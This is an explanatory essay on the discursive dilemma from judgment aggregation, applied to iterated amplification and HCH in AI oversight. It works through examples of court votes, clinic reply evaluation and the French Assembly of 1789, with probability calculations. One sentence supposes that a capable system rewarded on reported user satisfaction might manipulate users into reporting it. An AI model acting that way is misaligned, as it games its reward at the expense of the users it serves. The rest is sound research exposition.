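# When the discursive dilemma arises in amplification: many evaluators versus one consistent judge

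## What is the discursive dilemma, and how does amplification divide a judgment?

The discursive dilemma arises when a group votes on connected questions and the majority's answers contradict one another, even though every member answers consistently. The field of judgment aggregation studies such cases. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (Slavkovik, 2016) describes the field as the search for collective answers to yes-or-no questions where some answers constrain others.

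Amplification is a method from AI safety research for supervising an AI system whose work is too large or too difficult for one person to judge as a whole. The person gives parts of the judgment to assistants, who may be other people or AI models, and then combines their answers. A court with several judges also splits a case into issues and combines verdicts, so the discursive dilemma that arises in courts could in principle arise in amplification too.

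### The contract case

The standard example is a lawsuit. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract, and under the relevant doctrine he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and his conduct breached it. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, credit the case to the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*. Eleven years later Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, gave the three judges these votes:

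| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge X | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge Y | no | yes | no |
| Judge Z | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In Slavkovik's account, Judge Y thinks there was no contract, but that the defendant's conduct would have breached one had it existed. This is why Y's row can show a breach without a contract, which may look odd. All three judges follow the doctrine, but the majority judgments in the bottom row violate it, because the court finds a valid contract and a breach but no liability.

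The court still has to reach a verdict, and it has two obvious ways of counting votes. The judges can vote on each issue and let the doctrine determine the outcome, in which case the defendant loses. Or each judge can decide the whole case and the court can count only the final verdicts, in which case the defendant wins two to one. Kornhauser and Sager point out that both methods give the same outcome in most cases. They named the exceptions the doctrinal paradox, and in 1993 they proposed that a court facing one should hold a "metavote" on which method to use.

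The philosopher Philip Pettit saw that the problem extends beyond courts and introduced the name "discursive dilemma", as Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) recount in *Judgment Aggregation*. Grandi (2018), in *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, finds versions of the puzzle in work by Vacca from 1922 and Guilbaud from 1952, before either name existed. List and Pettit give the example of three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the device effective and the loss of pay bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. Every premise then passes two to one, so a vote on the premises would commit the company to the sacrifice even though all three workers vote against it.

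In both cases, each premise has majority support, but the majorities consist of different people, and only a minority, or nobody, belongs to all of them. Lawyers had mostly worried about having to choose between two procedures. List and Pettit drew the broader lesson that majority voting on every question can produce an irrational set of collective answers even when each person's answers are rational. They then proved that no procedure meeting a few undemanding conditions, all of which majority voting meets, can rule this out.

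### A reply to a patient

Suppose an AI system drafts replies to patients' messages for a clinic, and a reply may go out if and only if it is accurate (premise *p*) and respects the patient's wishes (premise *q*). A man recovering from cancer surgery asks when he can plan to return to work. Months ago he wrote that he did not want to hear statistics about recurrence. The draft includes a recurrence rate anyway, because it is relevant to his plans.

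Three evaluators check the draft. An evaluator is a person, a copy of a person or a single call to a model that gives a verdict on a question or part of one. Evaluator 1 finds nothing wrong. Evaluator 2 accepts the facts but thinks the clinic should honour the man's request. Evaluator 3 thinks a man who asks this question would want the rate, but considers the figure out of date.

| | *p*: accurate? | *q*: respects wishes? | Send? |
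| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Evaluator 2 | yes | no | no |
| Evaluator 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each row of this table is a *judgment set*, one evaluator's yes-or-no answers to all the premises and the conclusion. The list of all the evaluators' judgment sets is the *profile*. List and Pettit require each judgment set to be complete (the evaluator answers every question), consistent, and closed under logic, so that someone who accepts *p* and *q* also accepts whatever follows from them. An evaluator who is only 60% sure that the recurrence rate is right must still answer yes or no, and his degree of confidence is not recorded in the table.

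If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, the three evaluators' rows are (1,1,1), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). Each row satisfies the constraint that the third entry is 1 exactly when the first two are both 1. Taking the majority on each entry gives (1,1,0), which violates the constraint. Grandi defines a paradox in general as a way of aggregating, a profile of individual rows and a constraint such that every individual row satisfies the constraint but the aggregated row does not.

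The clinic has the same two ways out as the court:

- Under the **premise-based procedure**, the evaluators vote on *p* and on *q*, and the answer to "send?" follows from the result. Both premises pass two to one, so the reply goes out.
- Under the **conclusion-based procedure**, they vote only on whether to send it. The motion fails two to one, so the clinic holds the reply back.

Both results have drawbacks. In the first, the patient receives a message that two of the three evaluators would have rejected. In the second, the clinic rejects a draft but can't name a fault that a majority sees in it. If the clinic wants to use the verdict to train the drafting system, a bare "no" gives the system nothing to correct. List and Pettit mention a further option, in which the group lets its vote on the conclusion stand and gives up one of the premises. The clinic would then reject the reply and declare,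 for example, that the reply does not respect the patient's wishes, even though a majority judged that it does.

### Why an overseer needs help, and how amplification gives it

Three people reading a short letter can each judge the whole of it, but much of the interest in amplification comes from work that nobody can judge whole. Training a machine-learning system requires some way to score its output, and Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) argue in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that for some tasks no single person can do this. Their examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. Waiting years to see the results would make learning far too slow. Rewarding something easier to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, may teach a capable system to manipulate users into reporting satisfaction.

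*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) adds more ordinary reasons why a person's direct answer may be a poor guide. People have biases, limited time and mental capacity, and gaps in their expertise. The paper gives the example of deciding whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which takes detailed knowledge of both medicine and law. Similarly, a single checker at the clinic can be sure about the patient's wishes but lack the expertise to judge the recurrence rate.

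The answer of Christiano and colleagues is to let the overseer (the person whose judgment the scheme is meant to extend) work with several copies of the very system in training. They call the method iterated amplification. With H for the human overseer and X for the model, one round goes like this:

1. H receives a question Q and thinks of a sub-question that would help. X answers it. H asks another, and so on for a fixed number of sub-questions, and then writes an answer A to the original question.
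2. X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers, until it can give straight away roughly the answer that H reached with help.
3. H starts again with the improved X as assistant.

The first step is amplification. The second is called *distillation* because it condenses the slow work of a person and his assistants into one fast model. At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone. X first learns the easy answers H can give unaided, then the slightly harder ones H can assemble from easy ones, and its training target keeps changing as X improves. To reduce the human's work, Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how H picks sub-questions and combines the replies, and this model produces most of the training data.

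According to Harth (2020) in *A guide to Iterated Amplification & Debate*, distillation has to lose only a little competence, less than amplification gained, and it has to preserve alignment, so that if the overseer is honest, the model that imitates him is honest too. The method also depends on what Harth calls the Factored Cognition Hypothesis, that each question breaks down into easier ones whose answers determine the answer to the original. If the hypothesis fails at some level of difficulty, progress may stop there.

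In the 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues tested the hypothesis on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, rather than on anything like a clinic's letters. A hand-written program stood in for the human. The models learned the puzzles almost as fast as models trained on the correct answers, and they needed tens of thousands of example decompositions where ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that this sheds no light on whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. One small feature of the set-up does bear on the dilemma. When the sub-answers were inconsistent or inconclusive, the program returned a question mark instead of an answer. It could do this in the shortest-path puzzle because it could check whether the point X proposed as the next step was really a neighbour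 of the starting point, but nobody has a comparable test for whether a letter respects a man's wishes.

### HCH

If amplification continued indefinitely and distillation lost nothing, the result would be an idealised object called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Paul Christiano published the definition in January 2016 and later reposted it under his forum name. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man, Hugh, with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, without end. Christiano thinks HCH is, for now, the best way to specify precisely what a person's "enlightened judgment" would be, though he adds that it has plenty of problems.

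The definition is circular, and readers immediately asked how the chain of consultations could ever end. In the discussion under the post, Vaniver gave the usual answer that each copy answers his question if he can, and otherwise splits it into smaller questions and passes those down. If Hugh forwards each question unchanged, nobody does any work. paulfchristiano conceded that when the questions don't shrink, more than one pattern of answers can satisfy the definition, and somebody would have to rule out the bad ones.

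The trees can be very large. Another commenter proposed one with ten levels, in which each person has a day to think and can ask the level below ten questions. Christiano guessed that such a tree might get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, though he added that it depends on the person and that most people are less optimistic. The full tree would take about 1.1 billion person-days, and no trained model does all that work. As Harth notes, HCH could play perfect chess by searching every possible game, but a model that has to answer quickly can approximate such a tree only where a faster method exists.

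The clinic's tree is tiny. Each position in it is a *node*, which consists of one evaluator, the question he receives, and the sub-answers returned to him.

```
May the reply be sent?          (yes if and only if p and q)
|
+-- p: Is the reply accurate?
|      +-- Is the recurrence rate up to date?
|      +-- Is the advice about returning to work sound?
|
+-- q: Does the reply respect the patient's wishes?
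       +-- What has he asked for, and when?
       +-- Does his old request still hold, given what he asks now?
```

In HCH, the same person answers at every node. In a practical scheme, the nodes might be different raters or separate calls to one model. Each node receives only its own part of the judgment, so the one that answers *p* may have no record that the patient once asked the clinic to leave out statistics.

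### A premise about wishes

The two branches of this tree involve different kinds of disagreement. If evaluators disagree about whether the recurrence rate is up to date, at least one of them is mistaken, and further investigation ought to show who. The disagreement about *q* may remain however much they investigate. Evaluators 2 and 3 can read the same messages, agree on every date and word, and still differ on how much an old request should weigh against a question the man is asking today.

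Splitting *q* further helps up to a point. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* notes that values are entangled with facts, and some apparent clashes of values will turn out to be one evaluator not having seen the patient's earlier message. A node that looks up what he asked for can resolve those. But the question of weight remains at the bottom, as a separate subquestion. The same thing happens in the longest worked decomposition that Christiano and colleagues offer, a comparison of two designs for a city's public transport. They divide it into usefulness, cost and risk, and then divide cost into smaller items. The item "Evaluate our intrinsic time preferences" appears several levels down, next to estimates of interest rates and returns on other investments. It concerns how much people care about the future compared with the present, and people differ on that. Christiano and colleagues say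 openly that combining the sub-answers takes value judgments, and they hope that the model will learn these along with everything else.

If a question of this sort is a matter of taste, a vote on the outcome might be good enough. Kornhauser and Sager defend that view for preferences, using the example of three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Two of them think food quality should decide the matter, and a different pair thinks the ribs are better, yet two of the three want the bistro, one of them because it is nearby. This has the structure of the discursive dilemma, but that doesn't matter here. The friends should go to the bistro, because each is entitled to her own preference and owes the others no reasons for it.

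Judgments are different, on their account, because they appeal to a standard outside the person who makes them. Premise *q* is a judgment because the patient has the final say over his own wishes, and the evaluator can get them wrong. So the evaluators' reasons matter, and we can't dismiss a clash between their reasons and their verdicts as we can in the dinner example.

It also doesn't seem safe to assume that evaluators would agree if they thought for longer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* expects individuals and cultures to keep disagreeing about which actions are good or bad, even with all the knowledge and time they could want. It recommends that a system facing such a disagreement either choose an action that is reasonable on either view or return the decision to people for more deliberation. At the clinic, a draft without the recurrence rate might satisfy everyone, but if it can't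 answer the man's question without the rate, he has to wait while people deliberate.

### Does dividing the work create a group?

The tree for the clinic's letter has a node for *p* and a node for *q*, and the top node joins their answers without a vote. The contract case also needs several judges whose judgment sets differ in a particular way, and a rule that pools their answers question by question. The designers of these schemes mostly had a single overseer in mind, and Christiano and colleagues count it as an advantage over human organisations that with copies of one model there are no conflicting preferences to manage. But Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that alignment methods tend to combine the values of many people, often without doing so explicitly. When a scheme draws its raters from a crowd, their answers may be combined by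 a vote that nobody deliberately designed. Does dividing a judgment among copies of one person, or among different raters, supply both the differing judgment sets and the rule that pools them?

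## What pattern of disagreement does the dilemma need, and how likely is it?

Evaluators can disagree a great deal without producing the dilemma. Suppose one evaluator accepts every claim about the clinic's letter and another rejects every claim. A third evaluator then breaks every tie, so the majority's answers are the same as his, and they are consistent because his are. The dilemma needs a particular pattern of disagreement, which we can find for two premises by counting.

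### Three kinds of evaluator

A consistent evaluator can judge the letter in only four ways. He accepts both premises and would send it, or he accepts only *p*, accepts only *q*, or rejects both, and in those three cases he would hold it back. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010), in *A General Method for Deciding About Logically Constrained Issues*, write *x*, *y*, *z* and *u* for the shares of a panel that hold these four views, in that order. The share that accepts *p* is then *x* + *y*, the share that accepts *q* is *x* + *z*, and the share that would send the letter is just *x*. With an odd number of evaluators, so that there are no ties, the question-by-question majority contradicts itself exactly when

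*x* + *y* > ½,  *x* + *z* > ½  and  *x* < ½.

*Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List 2002) gives the same condition in terms of head counts. The reverse contradiction, in which a majority would send the letter but a majority rejects one of the premises, can't occur because everyone who would send the letter accepts both premises.

Since *x* is below one half, *x* + *y* can exceed one half only if *y* is above zero, and the same goes for *z*. Adding the first two inequalities gives 2*x* + *y* + *z* > 1, which means *x* > *u* because the four shares add up to 1. So the panel must contain three kinds of evaluator: some who accept both premises, some who accept only *p* and some who accept only *q*. It may also include some who reject both premises, but fewer than accept both. A panel of three must have one evaluator of each of the three required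 kinds, which is the profile the clinic had.

If any of the three kinds is missing, the dilemma can't arise, however large the panel is. For example, if nobody accepts only *q*, then everyone who accepts *q* also accepts *p* and would send the letter, so a majority for *q* is also a majority for sending.

The dilemma can also arise when evaluators look for faults instead of merits. Suppose the clinic holds a letter back if it is inaccurate *or* disregards the patient's wishes. One of three evaluators finds only that the letter is inaccurate, and another finds only that it disregards the patient's wishes. The majority votes against each fault two to one, but two of the three evaluators would hold the letter back. List treats this "disjunctive" version as the original with yes and no swapped, so every condition and probability below also applies to it.

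### How much dissent is enough

Splitting a judgment usually gives more than two premises. For *k* premises, let the dissent rate *d*ᵢ be the share of evaluators who reject premise *i* although the majority accepts it. Each dissent rate must be below one half, or the premise fails. An evaluator rejects the conclusion if he dissents on at least one premise. The share who do so can't be larger than the sum of all the dissent rates, and it equals the sum only if nobody dissents twice. For the dilemma this share has to exceed one half, so two things must hold:

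every *d*ᵢ < ½,  and  *d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ > ½.

The average dissent rate must therefore exceed 1/(2*k*), which is 25% for two premises and 5% for ten. Dividing a judgment into more parts means that less disagreement on each part can produce the dilemma. If 100 evaluators check ten points in a letter and a different six people reject each point, every point passes by 94 votes to 6, but 60 of the 100 evaluators would hold the letter back.

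A large sum of dissent rates doesn't guarantee a dilemma, though. If the same 40 people out of 100 reject all ten points, the dissent rates add up to 4, eight times the bound. The other 60 accept everything, so the majority's answers are consistent. A smaller example shows that the votes on the premises can be identical and the outcome different:

| | Panel 1: *p* | *q* | Send? | Panel 2: *p* | *q* | Send? |
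| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Evaluator B | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Evaluator C | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Evaluator D | yes | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Evaluator E | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Votes in favour | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

In both panels, *p* passes by four to one and *q* by three to two, so the dissent rates are 20% and 40%, which add up to more than one half. Panel 1 is in the dilemma because three different people cast the three dissenting votes. In Panel 2, Evaluator E casts two of them, so only two people would hold the letter back.

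If the clinic has only the vote counts for each premise, it can sometimes rule out the dilemma but can never confirm it. The dilemma is impossible when the dissent rates add up to one half or less. When each rate is below one half but their sum is above it, the dilemma occurs if the dissent is spread over as many people as possible, but not if it is concentrated on the same people.

### When evaluators line up

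The evaluators in Panel 2 differ only in how strict they are. A, B and C accept everything, D rejects one premise, and E rejects both. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, calls such profiles *unidimensionally aligned*. This means we can arrange the evaluators in a row so that, on every question, all those who say yes stand to one side of all those who say no. The order must be the same for every question, including the conclusion, but the yes votes may be on the left for one question and on the right for another.

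Majority voting gives consistent answers when a profile is aligned. With an odd number of evaluators, one is in the middle of the row. If a majority says yes to a question, those evaluators fill the row from one end to beyond the middle, so the middle evaluator is among them. The same holds if a majority says no. The majority therefore agrees with the middle evaluator on every question, and his answers are consistent. In Panel 2 the middle evaluator is C. He isn't a dictator, since somebody else may be in the middle when the panel judges the next letter.

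With two premises, alignment means that at least one of the three kinds of evaluator described above is absent. List notes that alignment is sufficient but not necessary for avoiding the contradiction, so it is stricter than the clinic needs. If three evaluators out of five accept both premises, one accepts only *p* and one accepts only *q*, they cannot be arranged in a row that satisfies alignment. But a majority still accepts both premises and the conclusion, so there is no contradiction.

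An ordinary political spectrum does not guarantee alignment either. List, in *Collective Wisdom*, retells a case that the political theorist Jon Elster reported from the French Constituent Assembly of 1789, which was debating whether the country should have two legislative chambers or one. Three groups of roughly equal size had these views:

- The reactionaries wanted to destabilise the regime. They thought two chambers would stabilise it, so they were against two chambers.
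- The moderates wanted stability, thought two chambers would provide it, and were in favour.
- The radicals wanted stability too, but expected two chambers to have the opposite effect, so they were against.

A majority wanted stability, a majority thought that two chambers would bring it, and a majority opposed two chambers. The groups can be ordered naturally from right to left, and each premise separates one end from the rest. Only the reactionaries, on the right, rejected the goal, and only the radicals, on the left, rejected the prediction. The conclusion instead separates the middle from both ends, because only the middle supported two chambers. The Assembly voted on the conclusion alone and rejected two chambers. Elster thinks that votes on the premises might have reversed the result if nobody had voted strategically, which he admits is a big assumption.

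Christian List doubts that a group can count on alignment, even among experts who judge purely factual matters and have no conflicts of interest. He has found some evidence that discussion moves people's views towards alignment, but evaluators in many rating schemes work separately and don't discuss their judgments.

### Why changing the voting rule isn't enough

If a panel isn't aligned, it is natural to look for a better rule than majority voting. But according to the theorem of List and Pettit, no rule satisfies all of the following conditions:

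- **Any consistent profile is allowed.** The rule must produce a result for every possible profile, as long as each evaluator is consistent.
- **The rule treats evaluators alike.** If two evaluators swap their judgment sets, the group's answers stay the same.
- **The rule treats questions alike.** The group's answer to a question depends only on the evaluators' answers to that question, and it depends on them in the same way for every question.
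- **The output is consistent and complete.** The group answers every question, does not contradict itself, and accepts whatever follows from its answers.

The theorem covers any group of two or more people and any list of questions that includes *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and the negation of "*p* and *q*".

List and Pettit's result depends most on the condition about questions, which they themselves call demanding. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2014) separates this condition into two requirements. Under *independence*, the group's answer on accuracy can't change merely because some evaluators changed their minds about the patient's wishes. Under *neutrality*, if exactly the same people support two statements, the group must accept both or neither.

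The clinic's letter is enough to prove the theorem for three evaluators. A rule that treats all evaluators alike and all questions alike can consider only how many evaluators accept each statement. Two evaluators accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two accept "*p* and *q* are not both true", so the rule must accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the rule rejects all three, it must accept "*p* and *q*" to be complete, because it has rejected the negation. But "*p* and *q*" implies *p*, which the rule has rejected. For larger odd panels, List and Pettit add evaluators in pairs, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, so that each of the three statements gains one vote per pair. For even panels, they use a profile in which "*p* and *q*" and its negation are tied.

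So any rule that avoids the dilemma has to violate one of the conditions. The premise-based procedure violates the condition about questions, since it ignores what evaluators think of the conclusion. Giving up only the equal treatment of evaluators gains very little. In *Collective Wisdom*, List reports a theorem he and Franz Dietrich published in 2007, which shows that without that condition, if the questions are connected in a non-trivial way, the only rules left are to adopt one fixed person's answers or their opposite.

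The theorem guarantees that any rule that treats all evaluators alike and all questions alike will fail on at least one profile. It doesn't show how often the clinic will encounter such a profile.

### Three evaluators

To estimate how likely the dilemma is, we need a model of how evaluators answer. In the simplest one, each evaluator accepts each premise with the same probability *a*, independently of the other evaluators' answers and of that evaluator's own answer to the other premise.

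With three evaluators and two premises, the dilemma needs one evaluator of each kind. A given evaluator accepts both premises with chance *a*², only *p* with chance *a*(1 − *a*), and only *q* with the same chance. The three evaluators can take these three roles in six ways, so the probability of the dilemma is

6 × *a*² × *a*(1 − *a*) × *a*(1 − *a*) = 6*a*⁴(1 − *a*)².

If evaluators toss a coin for every answer (*a* = 0.5), the probability of a dilemma is 9.4%, which matches List's figure for a panel of three. The probability peaks at 13.2% when *a* = ⅔ and falls to 3.9% at *a* = 0.9. It is lower when *a* is small because the majority often rejects a premise, and lower when *a* is near 1 because too few evaluators dissent.

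We can extend this to any number of premises and any odd number of evaluators. Whenever a majority accepts the conclusion, a majority accepts every premise as well. So the probability of the dilemma is the chance that all the premises pass, minus the chance that the conclusion passes. If M(*a*) is the chance that a majority says yes when each person does so with chance *a*, then the probability of the dilemma is

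M(*a*)ᵏ − M(*a*ᵏ).

For three evaluators, M(*a*) = 3*a*² − 2*a*³, and with two premises this reduces to the formula above. The effect of adding premises is large:

| Number of premises | Average dissent must exceed | Chance of dilemma, three evaluators, *a* = 0.9 | Very large panel: dilemma near certain for *a* between 0.5 and |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 25% | 3.9% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 16.7% | 9.9% | 0.79 |
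| 5 | 10% | 23.3% | 0.87 |
| 10 | 5% | 47.3% | 0.93 |

Three evaluators who each accept 90% of premises would face the dilemma on about one letter in 25 if each letter has two premises, and on almost half of all letters if each has ten. The chance peaks at about 54% with sixteen premises, then falls because it becomes more likely that at least one premise is rejected by a majority.

### Larger panels

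The last column of the table comes from List's results for large panels. In a large panel, the shares *x*, *y*, *z* and *u* are close to the probabilities that an evaluator holds each view. As the panel grows, the chance of the dilemma approaches 1 if those probabilities satisfy the three inequalities, and 0 if they clearly violate any of them. For independent answers to *k* premises, the chance approaches 1 when *a* > ½ and *a*ᵏ < ½, which means *a* must lie between 0.5 and 2^(−1/*k*).

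This corresponds to an average dissent rate of at least 29% for two premises and 6.7% for ten. These are slightly above the minimum rates of 25% and 5% because, when answers are independent, some people dissent more than once by chance. The minimum rates only make the dilemma possible, whereas here a large panel will almost certainly have it.

How quickly panels approach these limits depends on how close the probabilities are to a boundary. List calculated the following chances for two premises. Each column heading gives the percentage chances that an evaluator accepts both, only *p*, only *q*, or neither:

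| Panel size | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 30 / 25 / 25 / 20 | 49 / 20 / 20 / 11 | 51 / 20 / 20 / 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 9.4% | 11.3% | 11.8% | 12.2% |
| 11 | 21.6% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 34.3% |
| 101 | 25.0% | 71.1% | 58.0% | 42.0% |
| 1,001 | 25.0% | 99.9% | 73.7% | 26.3% |

The first column is the coin-tossing case. Each premise passes half the time, so both pass a quarter of the time. In a large panel the conclusion almost never passes, because only about 25% of evaluators accept it, so the limit is 25%. This limit holds only if the four views are exactly equally likely. The last two columns are nearly the same for small panels but eventually go to opposite limits, because slightly less than half of evaluators accept both premises in one column and slightly more than half do in the other. This difference hardly matters for a clinic with three or eleven evaluators, but it would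 matter for a company that collected hundreds of ratings of each letter.

Consulting more people makes some voting paradoxes less likely, but it can make the discursive dilemma more likely. List compares the dilemma with Condorcet's paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. He uses similar assumptions for both, with voters who are somewhat better than chance at finding the right answer. As the group grows, the probability of a Condorcet cycle approaches zero, whereas the discursive dilemma becomes near certain if all the premises are true and the voters are not especially accurate.

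So far, *a* has been only the probability that an evaluator accepts a premise. To connect it with accuracy, List supposes that each premise is either true or false and that each evaluator judges it correctly with a probability above one half, which he calls competence. If the letter is accurate and respects the patient's wishes, *a* equals competence, and a large panel with competence between 0.5 and 0.71 will almost certainly face the dilemma. If one of the premises is false, a large panel will almost certainly reject that premise, and no dilemma arises. So under these assumptions, a very large panel that faces the dilemma is probably evaluating a letter that meets both conditions.

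That would be a reason to trust the premises over the conclusion. Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz studied this issue in 2001, and List re-derives and extends some of their results. They asked which procedure is more likely to reach the truth, while List mainly asks how often the two procedures disagree. The answers are related because the procedures disagree in exactly the cases where the dilemma occurs. Bovens and Rabinowicz found that the premise-based procedure is always at least as good at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. If only the verdict matters, the conclusion-based procedure does better when some premise is false, because it is less likely to produce a yes.

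For a panel of three with competence 0.6, the premise-based procedure approves a sound letter 42% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 30%. If the letter has one of the two faults, the premise-based procedure wrongly approves it 23% of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 15%. Neither performs well, and which is better depends on how common faulty letters are and how much harm they do.

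### What the independence assumption hides

All the figures that use a single acceptance rate *a* assume that an evaluator's view of the patient's wishes has nothing to do with his view of the facts. List warns that his results on competence depend heavily on this assumption, and that strong dependence between a person's judgments on the two premises would "drastically" reduce the chance of the dilemma. We can see by how much if we hold the acceptance rate for each premise at ⅔ and vary only how each evaluator's two answers go together:

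| Each evaluator's two answers | Accept both / only *p* / only *q* / neither | Three evaluators | Very large panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| He never rejects both | 3/9, 3/9, 3/9, 0 | 22.2% | near certain |
| His answers are independent | 4/9, 2/9, 2/9, 1/9 | 13.2% | near certain |
| Half the time, he gives one answer to both | 5/9, 1/9, 1/9, 2/9 | 4.1% | near zero |
| He always gives one answer to both | 6/9, 0, 0, 3/9 | 0% | zero |

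In the third row, an evaluator answers both questions from an overall impression of the letter half the time and judges the premises separately the other half. This cuts the chance of the dilemma for three evaluators by more than two thirds. For a very large panel at this acceptance rate, the dilemma disappears once evaluators answer from an overall impression more than a quarter of the time.

Dependence can also increase the risk, as the first row shows. If each evaluator stops looking after finding one fault, nobody rejects both premises, and the dilemma becomes more likely than it would be with independent answers. The same would happen if one evaluator cared mainly about facts and another mainly about patients' wishes. So the clinic can't treat the figure for independent answers as a worst case.

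A different kind of dependence holds *between* evaluators. They may all have read the same guidelines, or all notice the same striking sentence in the letter. Suppose that on each premise there is a chance *s* that all three evaluators adopt one common answer, and that otherwise they judge independently. In a panel of three, the dilemma requires a lone dissenter on each of the two premises, so neither answer can be a common one. The probability therefore becomes

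(1 − *s*)² × 6*a*⁴(1 − *a*)².

With *s* = ½ and *a* = ⅔, the chance of the dilemma falls from 13.2% to 3.3%. The reduction can be larger for big panels and many premises. At *a* = 0.9 with ten premises, a very large panel of independent evaluators is almost certain to face the dilemma. If the evaluators share a common answer on each premise half the time, the chance is about 13%. The dilemma then arises only if they judge at least seven premises independently and the panel accepts all the rest.

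There is more than one way to model knowing nothing about the evaluators. *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions*, the 2005 published version of List's paper, considers an "impartial anonymous culture" alongside the coin-tossing model. It assumes that every possible tally of the four views is equally likely. Three evaluators can produce 20 different tallies, and only one gives the dilemma, so the chance is 5%, compared with 9.4% in the coin-tossing model. For a very large panel it is 12.5%, compared with 25%. Each premise still has an even chance of passing, but panels in which most people agree with one another are more common than in the coin-tossing model.

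Changing what evaluators report can matter more than any of this. Wenmackers, Vanpoucke and Douven (2014), in *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision*, model people who revise their views by averaging them with the views of others who think similarly. In their model, a person's chance of ending up with an inconsistent view is always below 2%. That chance falls with more people and more issues, which is the reverse of what List finds. The two results are compatible because they concern different kinds of views. A view in this model is a list of the ways the world might be, so someone who is unsure can leave several possibilities open. He becomes inconsistent only if he rules out every possibility, which is harder when there are more of them. List's evaluators, like the clinic's, must answer yes or no to every premise.

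An average acceptance rate can also mislead because letters differ. Suppose evaluators accept 90% of premises overall. If they did so independently on every letter, a very large panel judging two premises would almost never face the dilemma, since 0.9 is well above 0.71. But the 90% might be an average in which evaluators accept every premise on three quarters of letters and have only a 60% chance of accepting each premise on the other quarter. The large panel would then face the dilemma on nearly all of that quarter. For a panel of three, the same mixture only lowers the chance of the dilemma from 3.9% to 3.1%.

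List concludes that the dilemma "may be quite likely", because middling competence seems realistic. His argument is theoretical, and he offers only anecdotal support from actual votes. The best example is a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of a 1990 California referendum on three related environmental proposals. Voters accepted two of the proposals and rejected the third, but less than 6% of the voters sampled had chosen that combination. This wasn't a discursive dilemma, because nobody voted on a conclusion that depended on all three. List presumes that voters would have rejected the winning combination if the state had asked them to approve it as a package. Nobody could have learned this from the separate results on the three proposals, because the 6% figure came from a sample of individual voters' choices. For the same reason, a clinic that wants to know its own risk of the dilemma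 has to keep each evaluator's complete judgment set for every letter, not only the number of votes for each premise.

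## Do copies of one person in HCH produce the dilemma?

In HCH, the idealised tree in which Hugh consults copies of himself, the two premises can go to different copies. One copy answers whether the letter is accurate, another answers whether it respects the patient's wishes, and the copy at the top combines their answers. Each question gets a single answer without a vote. The dilemma requires conflicting majorities, so it can't occur in the tree's output.

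Even so, the tree can send a letter that most of the copies would have refused. Whether that failure resembles the dilemma depends on what the copies' judgment sets would be if each copy judged both premises and the conclusion.

### One copy for each premise

In *Group knowledge and group rationality*, List calls this arrangement a *distributed premise-based procedure*. A group divides into subgroups, each of which specialises in one premise and votes only on that premise. The group then derives its conclusion from the results. HCH is the smallest version, with a single specialist for each premise, so that specialist's answer serves as the vote.

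If the top copy says yes exactly when both sub-answers are yes, the tree's answers always satisfy the clinic's rule. By the impossibility theorem, a procedure can achieve this only if it violates at least one of the theorem's conditions, and the distributed procedure violates two. It treats questions differently, because the answer on whether to send the letter depends on the answers to other questions, not on anyone's overall verdict. It also treats evaluators differently, because only one of them influences whether the letter counts as accurate.

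The unequal treatment of evaluators matters when they disagree. Suppose two of the clinic's three original evaluators fill the two nodes. Evaluator 1 accepted both premises, Evaluator 2 accepted only *p* (accuracy), and Evaluator 3 accepted only *q* (the patient's wishes). There are six possible assignments:

| Answers *p* | Answers *q* | Sub-answers | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | yes, no | hold back |
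| Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 3 | yes, yes | send |
| Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 1 | yes, yes | send |
| Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | yes, yes | send |
| Evaluator 3 | Evaluator 1 | no, yes | hold back |
| Evaluator 3 | Evaluator 2 | no, no | hold back |

The letter goes out under half of the assignments and is held back under the other half, though nobody changes his mind between the rows. The outcome in the French Assembly of 1789 also depends on who decides which question. List works out what happens if the reactionaries decide whether stability is desirable and the moderates decide whether two chambers would bring it. The reactionaries reject the goal, so the proposal fails. But if the radicals had decided on the goal and the reactionaries on the prediction, the Assembly would have adopted two chambers, which both the radicals and the reactionaries opposed.

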